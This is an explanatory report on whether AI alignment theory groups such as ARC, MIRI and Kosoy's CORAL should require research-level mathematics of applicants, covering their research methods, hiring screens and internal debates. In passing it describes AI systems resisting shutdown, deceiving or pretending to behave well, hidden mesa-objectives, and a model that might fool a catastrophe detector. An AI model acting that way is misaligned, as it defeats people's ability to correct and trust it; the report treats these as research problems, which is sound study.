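# Mathematical ability as an entry requirement for AI alignment theory

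## What alignment theory is and what mathematical maturity means

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Developers train a modern model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. A model that scores well may still be pursuing something nobody wanted. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, says that powerful models could cause harm if they were "trying" to manipulate and deceive people, and that the goal is to train them to be helpful and honest instead.

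Much of this research is experimental. A researcher changes an existing model's training or instructions and measures what happens. Alignment theory has the same goal but relies more on definitions, arguments and proofs than on experiments. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Will Petillo gives the example of whether seeking power follows by default from wanting things or is a quirk of human evolution. Petillo says that anyone can join an informal debate about this, but that disagreements turn into a clash of intuitions. A theorist would try to define "wanting" and "power" precisely enough that one side could be proved wrong.

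The two branches also throw ideas away differently. An experimenter builds the thing and watches it fail. ARC rejects a proposed algorithm as soon as it can see any plausible story about how the algorithm eventually breaks down, which disposes of most proposals on paper. That is fast, and it has a cost that ARC concedes: the method may miss approaches that work only because real models have some helpful structure. (The border is not sharp. Some theorists pair each theorem with an experiment, and the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *Learning Theory*, treats the question of how training shapes a model's behaviour in new settings as part of its own alignment agenda.)

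### The groups that recur

The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. By its own account, MIRI worked on foundational mathematical problems in alignment from 2013 to 2018, later grew pessimistic about solving them in time, and now campaigns for a halt to AI development. In 2024 it parted ways with its agent foundations researchers, who study what it means for a system to have goals and act on them (MIRI 2024, June newsletter). MIRI matters here mostly for the style of work it started and the people it trained.

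ARC works on formal explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. Its founder, Paul Christiano, previously ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI.

CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is Vanessa Kosoy's group. It pursues her learning-theoretic agenda, which aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents (Kosoy, 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*). Learning theory is the mathematics of how much data and computation an algorithm needs before its predictions or decisions become reliable. Kosoy hopes to extend it until one can prove, under stated assumptions, that a given AI design is safe. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her undated request for funding to hire a third researcher, lists a team of two, Kosoy and Alex Appel. One of the most likely ways it gives for the project to fail is that the new hire is not skilled enough.

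Many newcomers meet these groups through the MATS fellowship, a 10-week programme in Berkeley. The programme is divided into streams, each run by a mentor or group that chooses and supervises its own fellows. ARC and Kosoy have both run streams. Across the theory track, MATS asks for "serious mathematical maturity", a phrase that mathematicians often use but seldom define.

### Mathematical maturity

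In *Using Mathematical Maturity to Shape our Teaching, our Careers and our Departments* (2014), a mathematician at Williams College in Massachusetts supposes that most colleagues take mathematical maturity to be mainly about understanding proofs. The author cannot quite define it but has seen students gain it, usually in a first course in real analysis or abstract algebra, when someone who was struggling to pass suddenly starts doing A work.

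Others define mathematical maturity by listing its parts. The American Mathematical Society blog post *Precise Definitions of Mathematical Maturity* (2019) reproduces a list of skills a mathematics degree should train. Some concern proof: recognising and making rigorous arguments, and assessing whether a solution is correct. Others are needed before there is a proof, such as stating problems carefully, finding the essential features of a complex situation, and devising and testing conjectures. In the rest of this report, mathematical maturity means the ability to read, build and check proofs and to turn a vague question into a precise one, as distinct from knowing particular results.

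The Fields medalist Terence Tao gives the clearest account of how the halves fit together. The philosophy blog post *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013) sets out the three stages he sees in a mathematician's training.

At the pre-rigorous stage, students work from pictures and examples. A derivative is the slope of a curve, and a function "approaches" a value if it visibly gets close. At the rigorous stage, they learn to replace the picture with a definition. "x² approaches 4 as x approaches 2" now means that for every margin ε > 0, however small, there is a distance δ > 0 such that x² is within ε of 4 whenever x is within δ of 2. Students can check this claim, and checking it catches mistakes they would miss in the picture. At the post-rigorous stage, mathematicians think in pictures again, but the pictures are better, and they can return to the definition when someone objects.

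Tao's advice page, *On requests for career advice*, warns against getting stuck at the middle, rigorous stage. Some students discard their intuition when they learn rigour and can afterwards process mathematics only formally. They can verify a proof line by line and still have no idea which theorem would be worth proving. Tao wants rigour to destroy bad intuition and sharpen good intuition, until "every heuristic argument naturally suggests its rigorous counterpart, and vice versa". Someone still at the pre-rigorous stage may have plenty of ideas about what to prove but no way of noticing which are false.

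### Four abilities that go by one name

"Strong in mathematics" can mean at least four things, and a person can have one without the others.

The Williams students acquired undergraduate fluency with proofs. Given a clear statement and the relevant definitions, a student with this fluency can write a correct argument and spot a broken one. Someone else supplies the statement, and it is already known to be true.

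Graduate knowledge of a field consists of results and techniques. MATS's page for Kosoy's earlier stream, *Agent Foundations*, lists theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis as relevant background. A good student can learn these from books, given time, and a skilled mathematician from another area may know little about them.

In this report, "research-level mathematics" means having proved new and non-trivial theorems. The definition doesn't require a doctorate because Kosoy has led CORAL's research while still a PhD student at the Technion in Israel. Kosoy's stream page lists knowledge of mathematical fields, "proving difficult original theorems", and turning a vague description into something rigorous as separate skills. Coursework does little to teach the last two. *A Tale of Two Rigours*, an essay on mathematical education, says the usual way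 to pass them on is to pair students with mentors and hope "that something rubs off".

Another kind of mathematical ability is skill at competition problems, such as those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which have short solutions that a contestant can find in an hour or two. Tao calls competitions fun but "very different activities" from research. Olympiad training may help a researcher finish an individual step quickly, but most of a research solution comes from reading the literature, trying special cases and looking for counterexamples, often for months. A timed test with neat answers will tend to measure competition skill and undergraduate fluency, even if it is meant to measure something else.

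### Four steps of theory work

Alignment theory involves choosing a problem, formalising it, proving or refuting the formal statement, and judging whether the result bears on real AI systems. ARC's recent research includes all four steps.

**Choosing.** The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins from a simple safety plan. Build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that set it off, and train the model to stop producing such outputs. For this one needs to know how often the model would trip the detector. The obvious method is sampling, which means running random inputs and counting, and it is hopeless when catastrophes are rare. Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The joint chance is one in 10¹⁸, and sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs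 to find it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately, in about three million runs altogether, and multiply. So ARC chose as its problem to beat sampling by understanding a network's internal structure. (It left for another day the worry that a clever model might fool the detector.)

**Formalising.** ARC's first attempt at a precise claim was roughly that every network has a short explanation of its structure from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output, as accurately as sampling would in the same time. This claim is nearly empty, because the "explanation" could simply be the answer, written down. ARC fixed this by giving the network a second, randomly chosen input and requiring good estimates on average over all its values. A short explanation can't list an answer for each value. One word in the revised statement, "mechanistic", still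 lacks a formal definition. Loosely, it means that the algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure and not extrapolate from a sample of runs. ARC acknowledges this gap but considers the statement formal enough to guide research.

**Proving or refuting.** *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) settles a narrower case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain kind of neural network, here with n units in each layer. Its weights (the numbers that training would normally adjust) are random, and its inputs follow a bell curve. To estimate the average output with a mean squared error of order ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. The paper's method runs no samples. It carries an approximate description of the distribution of activity from layer to layer,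 using averages, covariances and their higher-order relatives, called cumulants. The paper proves that the basic version needs about as many operations as sampling. It also proves that, when the required error is small enough (ε² at most of order 1/n²), a refined version needs only on the order of n/ε² operations, which is fewer than sampling by a factor of n, ignoring constants.

Refuting a conjecture is as much a result as proving one. In the discussion under Kosoy's 2023 overview, a reader questioned a conjecture about how far an agent's best policy pins down its utility function, the measure of what it values. The reader asked whether one could change the utility function in situations that the best policy never reaches. One could, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and proposed ways to fix it.

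**Judging.** A researcher also has to judge what the theorem about random networks means for a real model. The experiments are encouraging. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, Wu and colleagues' method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer, which is the case that matters for the safety plan. But a network with random weights has not learned anything. ARC expects its methods to do even better on trained networks, because these have more structure to exploit, but for large models that is still a hope. The approach also needs a formal description of the inputs, which exists for a board game or a physics simulation, but it is much less clear what would serve for the things people type into a chatbot. The paper's proofs don't settle how much these gaps matter,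 so judging that requires a view about how developers build and use AI.

The steps often happen out of order. Tao observes that the exact statement of a lemma is often unclear until one has proved it, and people regularly return to the definitions after a proof fails. The division still helps define "conceptual work", which here means choosing problems, drawing distinctions and finding definitions before anything can be proved. Conceptual work includes all of the choosing step and much of the formalising step.

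### Gates and weighed factors

A selector can treat mathematical ability as a gate, meaning a minimum that applicants must meet whatever their other strengths, or as a weighed factor, which counts for or against them alongside everything else. MATS's listing for ARC's stream, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, has both kinds of criterion. It lists mathematical maturity at the level of a strong undergraduate as "Essential" and the ability to do productive research without a formal problem statement as "Preferred".

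Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher who also mentors at MATS, rates an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. He allows that someone excellent at philosophy with almost no mathematics could still be an acceptable choice.

The selection rule can change who gets in. Suppose Ana scores 9 out of 10 for philosophy and 2 for mathematics, while Ben scores 4 and 5. Adding the marks puts Ana ahead by 11 to 9. Multiplying them, as Demski does, puts Ben ahead by 20 to 18, because a very low mark reduces a product more than a sum. A gate requiring at least 4 for mathematics would exclude Ana before anyone compared the two. A test that applicants must pass before anyone reads the rest of their application is such a gate, even if it is advertised as one consideration among many.

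Several alignment theory groups require strong mathematical ability because they believe the work cannot be done without it. Their critics argue that this requirement excludes good conceptual thinkers and leaves the groups full of people who think alike.

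## Whether research-level mathematics is necessary, and whether it is enough

The claim that alignment theory needs research-level mathematics could mean that a group needs at least one member who can prove new theorems, that every member must be able to, or that every member must be able to by the time they join. A group that rejects applicants for lacking research-level mathematics relies on the third claim, but most of the published arguments support only the first.

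### Why a group would want theorems at all

Kosoy makes the fullest case for requiring research-level mathematics. With the safety proofs she hopes for, the only remaining doubt about a real AI would be whether it met their stated assumptions. Without such a proof, the argument that a design is safe is a series of plausible steps, any of which may be wrong or rely on an unstated assumption. Kosoy compares the remaining doubt to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol still fails a user whose password is a birthday. Somebody has to check the assumptions against the real system, and she expects this might take knowledge of physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. So even on her account, a complete team may need people whose main strength is outside mathematics.

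She also doubts that experiments alone can show how a result will carry over to larger models or new situations. And she thinks a theory helps even people who never calculate with it, just as the concepts of heat and entropy help someone reason informally about engines.

People often ask Kosoy what some abstract subproblem has to do with alignment. Her answer applies to any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands. An AI that lacks that aspect is probably not capable enough to protect humanity from unaligned AI. If an AI has it for reasons nobody understands, the AI is probably unaligned itself, because there are far more ways to be unaligned than aligned. This argument works only if the goal is an AI that plans and acts on humanity's behalf, which is the kind of solution Kosoy has in mind. Someone who hopes to get by with weaker systems under close supervision can accept an AI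 that lacks some aspect of agency.

In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, used a historical example to argue that each problem in alignment lies somewhere on a path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. In his example, philosophers wondered for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without running an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds.

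One of his examples is Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Hofstadter argued that two players who know they reason alike should cooperate. Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in MIRI's workshops turned this into a question about computer programs. They considered a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When this program plays a copy of itself, each copy needs a proof about the other. This looks circular, so a sensible person might guess that neither finds a proof and both defect.

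Both programs cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the programs cooperate. Discussing the problem in English would probably not have made anyone confident of this result.

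Muehlhauser thought that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". For example, Solomonoff induction is a formal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter ones more weight. Some very sophisticated thinkers announced that it had solved the problem of inductive inference, but for fairly subtle reasons it hadn't. Their mathematics was fine, but it didn't capture all of the original question. So a team needs someone who can prove theorems and someone who notices when a formal statement leaves out part of the problem.

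*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* disputes even the team claim. It points out that basically all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, intuition and "dumb hacks", and predicts that alignment will go the same way. That is a reasonable base rate, but it comes from work in which a failed attempt wastes some computing time and the researcher tries again. Kosoy worries about failures that first appear in a new setting, after the system has passed its tests. How far the base rate applies to alignment depends on how many serious failures will show up early enough to fix.

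### From the group to each member

Even if a group needs theorems, it doesn't follow that every member must be able to prove them. The argument that they must, which theorists tend to assume more than they state, goes roughly as follows. The group's results are theorems, so someone who can't prove things can't produce results or check them. In experimental work, a bad idea often leads to poor measurements, which anyone can see. Ideas about AI systems that don't exist yet can't be tested this way, and often the only way to expose a bad one is to attempt a proof or look for a counterexample. A member who can do neither must take colleagues' ideas on trust and has no way of noticing when their own are wrong.

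The intuition that an agent should learn quickly when there is little to learn fails in this way. Kosoy's overview gives a good counterexample, in which a terminal asks the agent for a password of 40 binary digits, gives no hint about individual digits, and makes the agent start again after a wrong entry. There are only 40 bits to learn, and someone who knew the password could get from any state to any other in about 40 keystrokes. But there are 2⁴⁰ possible passwords, so the agent will need around 550 billion attempts on average. So no general guarantee of fast learning in simple environments can hold, and an informal safety argument that relied on one would be wrong even though it seemed plausible.

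The example also shows a weakness in the argument for the member claim. Most people with an undergraduate course in the subject can follow the password argument, though fewer would have thought of it. Producing a result may take research-level mathematics, but a member with only mathematical maturity can usually check it, and so can catch errors and need not take much on trust.

Much also depends on a group's size and remaining work. In a team of two, like CORAL, each person has only the other to check their work. A group of fifteen could employ somebody who mainly chooses problems and questions definitions. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme helps little. Kosoy replies that her agenda has many problems that people can start on now and work on in parallel. If she is right, she and her collaborators have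 already done much of the choosing and formalising, and the next recruit's job is largely to prove things. That gives CORAL a good reason to hold to the member claim, but the reason doesn't apply to a group that is still working out what its problem is.

The clearest argument for treating mathematical ability as an entry requirement comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth thinks most of the field chooses problems because they are easy. He imagines two new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob picks an easier problem, gets results, and keeps his funding. As this repeats, the field comes to consist mostly of people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

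The remedy, on this view, is to recruit people who can make progress on the hard problems. In Wentworth's experience, physicists are the most notable example, and he puts the necessary ability and technical knowledge at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc". The credential itself isn't required, and he has only an undergraduate degree. After trying to train people who lacked the background, he concluded that nothing substitutes for years of technical study. If he is right, a ten-week fellowship can't provide that background, so selectors have to look for people who already have it.

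The evidence is one person's impression of people he has met, particularly at ILIAD, a conference for alignment theory. Most attendees came because they were already making progress on theory, so their success doesn't show how many others with the same training would make progress. Readers who reviewed the essay a year later disagreed about it. One said it was wrong on several checkable points, including the technical background of MATS fellows, and thought "recruit smarter people" was an uninteresting proposal. Another valued its description of how newcomers flinch away from hard problems, but thought that people with well-developed research taste can also do great work by following their curiosity.

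Wentworth's argument supports a very high technical bar for entry, but a proof-based test might reject some of the people he most wants. Physicists are trained to build approximate models of messy systems and test them, and many excellent physicists have never proved a theorem in the mathematician's sense.

### Learning the mathematics later

How much a newcomer can learn after joining depends on what they lack. Leong (2019), in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, asked about a project to build an online AI safety course, which had closed after its attempt at a study showed no significant improvement. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, answered that he wasn't excited about new courses to give people mathematical maturity. He said that such courses already existed and that, although mathematical thinking is extremely useful, "mathematical knowledge mostly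 isn't".

When someone asked what the difference was, Shah said that knowing Pythagoras's theorem is knowledge and being able to prove it from first principles is thinking. His idea of thinking extends beyond proofs. Somebody who works out that outliers affect a mean more than a median is doing it too, even without writing anything down. (Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and change the 5 to 100. The median stays at 3 while the mean goes from 3 to 22.)

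This is an argument against requiring a list of graduate topics. It doesn't weaken the case for requiring mathematical maturity, and if anything strengthens it, because Shah thinks most of the value lies there. He granted that knowledge is more useful for MIRI-style work, but guessed that it was still not that useful. RAISE is weak evidence about whether people can learn these things, because other commenters in the same discussion thought its team lacked experience of alignment research, so a better course might have worked.

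*My research agenda in agent foundations* describes learning mathematics on the job. Its author is naturally inclined to learn all of mathematics before starting research, but expects that the research would then never start. Instead, the author starts from research problems and studies a field only after wishing several times to have known it already, and considers this approach a success. But the author later decided to spend far more time on the equivalent of graduate classes, so Wentworth's years of technical study may still be necessary, but spread over the early part of a research career.

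That suggests that the entry claim is more plausible for short fellowships than for permanent positions. A fellow who has ten weeks can't spend eight of them on functional analysis, but a permanent researcher can if the group has the money and a mentor has the time. Soares, for example, was a software engineer at Google when he began working through the mathematics on MIRI's reading list. He joined the staff in 2014 after some months of this and co-authored MIRI's best-known theorem paper two years later.

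### Five ideas and the people who had them

Several of the field's standard concepts began as prose, and others needed theorems from the start. The cases below are well known because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the people with similar backgrounds who tried and produced nothing. The cases can therefore show that someone with a given background can succeed, but not how likely that is.

An AI is **corrigible** if it lets people correct it or switch it off. It is easy to put into words why this is difficult to achieve. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to develop the idea of corrigibility, has no degree, but he did very well in mathematics contests when he was young and had co-written formal work on self-modifying agents by 2013. In 2015 he published an attempt at a precise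 solution with Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, who has a doctorate in mathematics.

Let N be the score an AI expects if nobody presses its shutdown button, S the score it expects if somebody does, and p the chance of a press. Its overall expectation is (1 − p)N + pS. If N is larger than S, the AI gains by making p smaller, for example by hiding the button. The proposed fix was to pay the AI a bonus of N − S whenever somebody presses the button. The expectation becomes

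(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N.

Now p has vanished, so the AI gains nothing from interfering with the button. But it also gains nothing from keeping the button in working order, and it plans as if nobody will ever press it. Formalising the fix exposed this flaw, even though the fix sounds adequate in English. The central step is school algebra, however, and seeing what it means takes good judgement more than research-level mathematics.

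**Mesa-optimisation** happens when training, itself a search for a model that scores well, produces a model that also searches, in pursuit of its own goal. That goal may differ from the one the developers trained for. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors named the idea and gave it its standard treatment in 2019, in a long paper of definitions and informal arguments. (Yudkowsky had earlier written about something similar, which he called "demons".) Hubinger had just finished a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science, and one co-author, Scott Garrabrant, had a doctorate in mathematics.

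**Eliciting latent knowledge** (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal workings might register the theft, but training could teach it to answer questions as a person watching the footage would. The report proposes a series of training methods and describes how each could fail, an approach the Alignment Research Center still gives as its methodology. The argument is nearly all prose, but Christiano was a Putnam Fellow (a top-five finisher in the main North American undergraduate mathematics competition) and had published in theoretical computer science.

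Each of the three groups included somebody who could prove theorems but chose, at least for a while, to write in prose instead of mathematics, so these cases don't show that people without mathematical ability had the ideas. They do count against the member claim, because Hubinger led the work on mesa-optimisation with undergraduate training, and Cotra, whose degree was in electrical engineering and computer science, was a full co-author on ELK.

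**Logical induction** is different, because without its main theorem there would have been very little to report. In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, Soares among them, asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. They treated each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement turns out true. The prices are good if no trader who computes reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. This criterion might easily have been impossible to satisfy. The main theorem is that an algorithm, though an extremely slow one, satisfies it, and many other desirable properties then follow. Garrabrant and his co-author Andrew Critch had doctorates in mathematics.

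**Infra-Bayesianism**, which Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, addresses a weakness in the usual theory of learning, which tends to assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Kosoy points out that this is rarely so when the world contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, she never finishes. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be partial. For example, it might specify that every even-numbered digit in a sequence will be 0 and leave the odd-numbered digits open. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the action with the best worst-case expected result across that set.

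Anyone could suggest that an agent prepare for the worst case, but only proofs can show whether such an agent will learn from experience and whether it will later still agree with the plans it makes now. Kosoy had a mathematics degree and a career in the software industry, but no doctorate. Like logical induction, this case supports the team claim.

### Whether a great mathematician would be enough

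In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues against hiring the best mathematicians alive, which would be the obvious plan if mathematical ability were the main thing in short supply. He argues that people most easily gain a reputation for genius in fields where anyone competent can quickly tell whether a result is good, and that they may not do as well without that feedback. They also chose a field where their talent would be visible, which wasn't necessarily where it was most needed. The ability to notice what is lethal about a plan is rare, so they probably lack it, as most people do. Yudkowsky expects that if a funder paid a group of them $5 million each, they wouldn't know where the real difficulties were, and the funder couldn't tell whether their work was any good.

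He concedes that highly talented people have better odds than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, are genuinely interested and have done the reading. Many applicants to theory groups fit that description. His standard for a core researcher is far stricter, since it requires that the person could have written his list of problems unprompted.

The point about feedback seems right and important. Feedback is unusually good when writing a proof and unusually bad when choosing a research direction in alignment. The stricter standard is much less convincing. One reader objected that no other field works this way, and that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change independently. The standard would also be of little use for selecting people. Yudkowsky says the ability is opaque to him and he doesn't know how to train it in others, and he offers no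 test for it other than waiting to see who writes something.

The argument had already come up in 2021, when a reader asked Yudkowsky what he thought about "unironically" hiring Terence Tao. Yudkowsky said that MIRI would absolutely pay Tao if he wanted to work on the problem. But every adviser he had asked said that money can't get people at that level to work on what doesn't interest them, and MIRI had found this to be true of university professors. Others thought this was worth testing on Tao. One pointed out that John von Neumann had done contract work for extraordinary sums. Another wondered whether anyone had actually asked Tao, or whether people had inferred from his silence that he wasn't interested. Someone then quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had mentioned the subject to Tao and hoped that the world's best mathematicians would join in as AI became more dangerous.

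The more useful part of the exchange was about whether Tao would be any good at alignment. One participant held that mathematical thinking wasn't the bottleneck. They argued that alignment requires people to use what they know to build mental models that make correct predictions in unfamiliar territory, whereas mathematicians explore a domain that already exists. They said the people with interesting ideas tended to have a long-standing curiosity about philosophy and big questions, and that skill at political forecasting might be a better sign than mathematical ability.

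An opponent replied that the most famous mathematicians became famous by opening up new domains, and that forecasting mostly involves combining data and expert opinion, where too much creativity can even hurt. Alignment research is close to existing mathematics and theoretical computer science, and a world-class mathematician might be a thousand times as productive as an average researcher. Someone else cited Tao's mathematical analysis of how a boat can sail into the wind, or faster than it, as proof that he can model messy things.

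The sceptic conceded that mathematical genius might be quite highly correlated with being a great alignment researcher, but thought it unclear whether someone who had spent a whole career on pure mathematics could still redirect that talent, so age mattered a lot. The sceptic still believed in a separate skill, and thought alignment researchers could detect it in a trial period, much as English professors could tell whether Tao can write. The opponent found it laughable that researchers would judge Tao a poor fit when their field is so young and they disagree about the right approach.

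By the end, both sides accepted that mathematical talent counts strongly in someone's favour, but they still disagreed about whether anyone can recognise the other quality needed. Yudkowsky is an awkward ally for the sceptic here because he thinks the field can't distinguish real progress from noise. If he's right, a trial period run by existing researchers would mostly measure whether a newcomer agrees with them. Demski multiplies an applicant's philosophical and mathematical skill, which also assumes he can judge the philosophical part. The exchange has limited relevance to ordinary admissions because the sceptic's strongest worry was about people late in their careers, and most applicants are early in theirs.

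### Good mathematics that may not help

A group of strong mathematicians can also prove interesting results that make no difference to safety. Critics have made this objection most thoroughly against ARC.

For some years ARC has studied heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but give estimates and can be revised. For example, near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the chance that n is prime were independent of the chance that n + 2 is, both would be prime for about one n in 190, and adding up such estimates over all numbers suggests that there are infinitely many of these pairs. Anyone who notices a dependence, such as that n + 2 is odd whenever n is, can then correct the estimate. Mathematicians find this reasoning convincing although it isn't a proof. ARC hoped to formalise it and build an estimator that would apply it to neural networks.

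A reader of ARC's 2023 hiring announcement complained that ARC's main paper on the subject listed open problems without explaining why they were worth solving. The paper mentioned possible uses in machine learning only briefly, in its final appendix. The reader added that being open is a poor sign of a problem's value, because plenty of random mathematical statements are open too, and that taking a job at ARC would mean deferring to a vision ARC hadn't yet set out.

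A researcher at ARC called this reasonable and described one use in more detail, the plan to train a model against a catastrophe detector. The estimator would give the probability of failure when failures are too rare to find by sampling. This answers the complaint about motivation, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the estimator, which the same researcher considered the main technical risk.

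David Matolcsi raised a harder problem after working at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. ARC's plan required an explanation for whatever a network does, but some behavior has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did. ARC therefore has to accept some facts as brute regularities. But if it also accepts "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as a brute regularity, the method has explained nothing, and a model that is only pretending to behave would pass. Matolcsi reported that ARC often put off its hardest questions until somebody had solved this problem, and that nobody had made much progress on it.

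ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. One ARC researcher at first replied that a general framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something, even if the specific plan failed. After talking with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid the question of brute regularities. Matolcsi reports that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, and that his own estimate was much lower.

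The dispute was about what needs explaining, not whether a proof was correct, and a group with plenty of mathematical talent had left that conceptual question unresolved. Matolcsi also admits that in more than a year at ARC he never learned to describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who understood it best. The plan may have been unclear, or understanding it may have taken something that ARC's hiring hadn't selected for. Either way, mathematical skill wasn't enough. It still mattered, because an outsider who couldn't follow the technical work would have struggled to find the weak point.

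ARC's agenda has since changed, and ARC considers much of what is now central to it newer than Matolcsi's posts. In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a new answer to the objection. ARC no longer accepts any unexplained regularities inside a purely computational system. If a chess program becomes much less likely to win when it loses its queen, the method must predict by how much, more accurately than one could by playing out a set of games. Only facts about outside data may go unexplained, with a preference for simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to take as given, but "this model always behaves nicely" should not be, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

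This position is better than the old one, mainly because people could see it fail. ARC's results on random networks are a first step towards the computational half. The treatment of outside data is still a sketch, and the researcher who described it said it wasn't ARC's main focus. *Returning to ARC*, the executive director's explanation for rejoining the organisation, calls the whole agenda "an ambitious bet".

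## What theory groups ask of applicants and how they screen them

Theory groups publish their entry requirements, which makes it possible to check how many of them act on the claim that every member must be able to prove new theorems. Vanessa Kosoy does, and takes only applicants who have already proved some. ARC will supervise a strong undergraduate, and one MATS mentor lists no required qualifications at all. (These are minimums, and the people who get in may be well above them.)

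### How ARC's requirements followed its research

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted one or two more. *ARC is hiring!* was aimed mainly at people excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They didn't need a research background. ARC thought the work might especially suit creative people who already had ideas about ELK, "even if they don't work". It also valued broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, because it often took test cases and counterexamples from those fields. Experience of "designing algorithms, proving theorems, or formalizing concepts" would help too, but ARC required none of the three.

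Applicants had a two-hour remote interview, then a day on site, with a longer trial if they could manage one. There was no written test, which suited the work, since two hours of conversation is probably enough to see whether someone can propose a training method or find flaws in one.

By the summer of 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted more mathematics because its research had begun to run into "concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science", according to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. For about a year the team had mostly worked on heuristic arguments, which ARC described as a cross between formal proof and mechanistic interpretability. A computer can check a formal proof, but a proof doesn't allow uncertain conclusions. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts that people can understand, does allow them,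 but its researchers still define central terms such as "feature" informally. ARC wanted arguments that allowed uncertainty and that a machine could check. Writing a checkable estimate requires exact definitions and an algorithm, whereas one can attack an ELK proposal in ordinary prose.

ARC gave examples of the problems a recruit might face. Some were purely mathematical, such as matrix completion, filling in the missing entries of a grid of numbers so that the whole grid has some required property. ARC warned that these problems were unusually hard and well posed, and so better suited to prizes. Others were informal, like a blog post about gliders, the small moving patterns in a grid simulation called the Game of Life. A lot of the work fell in between, such as fixing the faults in cumulant propagation, an early form of the method in Wu and colleagues' 2026 paper.

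ARC's 2023 screen consisted of a three-hour take-home test of "math and computer science puzzles", a half-hour non-technical phone call and a one-day on-site interview. If ARC held the stages in the order it listed them, applicants now had to get through the puzzles before talking to anyone. The test didn't cover deciding what to work on, although ARC's three permanent researchers spent a significant share of their time on this and wanted new members to help.

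When ARC posted the notice on a forum, a reader asked whether it wanted olympiad-level theorists or just people who could handle graduate-level material. ARC answered that the questions varied but were generally easier than olympiad problems, and that graduates with relevant background should find them accessible. It said it was ultimately interested in research ability rather than in solving self-contained problems under time pressure, so it also looked at other signals, such as research record. It admitted that assessing research ability is "unfortunately very hard". I think ARC was right to make only a modest claim for the test.

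"Easier than an olympiad" also doesn't show how selective the test was, because an easy test with a high pass mark can screen out as many people as a hard one.

ARC expected most recruits to start as visiting researchers for one to three months, and expected to invite about half of them to stay. It would offer a permanent post straight away only to people with a "legible research track-record", but people with no original research could still apply to be visiting researchers.

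A trial is now the normal way to join the Alignment Research Center. The center offers visiting positions all year, usually for ten weeks, and most of its team joined that way. Direct hiring for permanent posts is still possible but has "significantly higher requirements". Most successful candidates have a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Machine learning experience helps but is not required.

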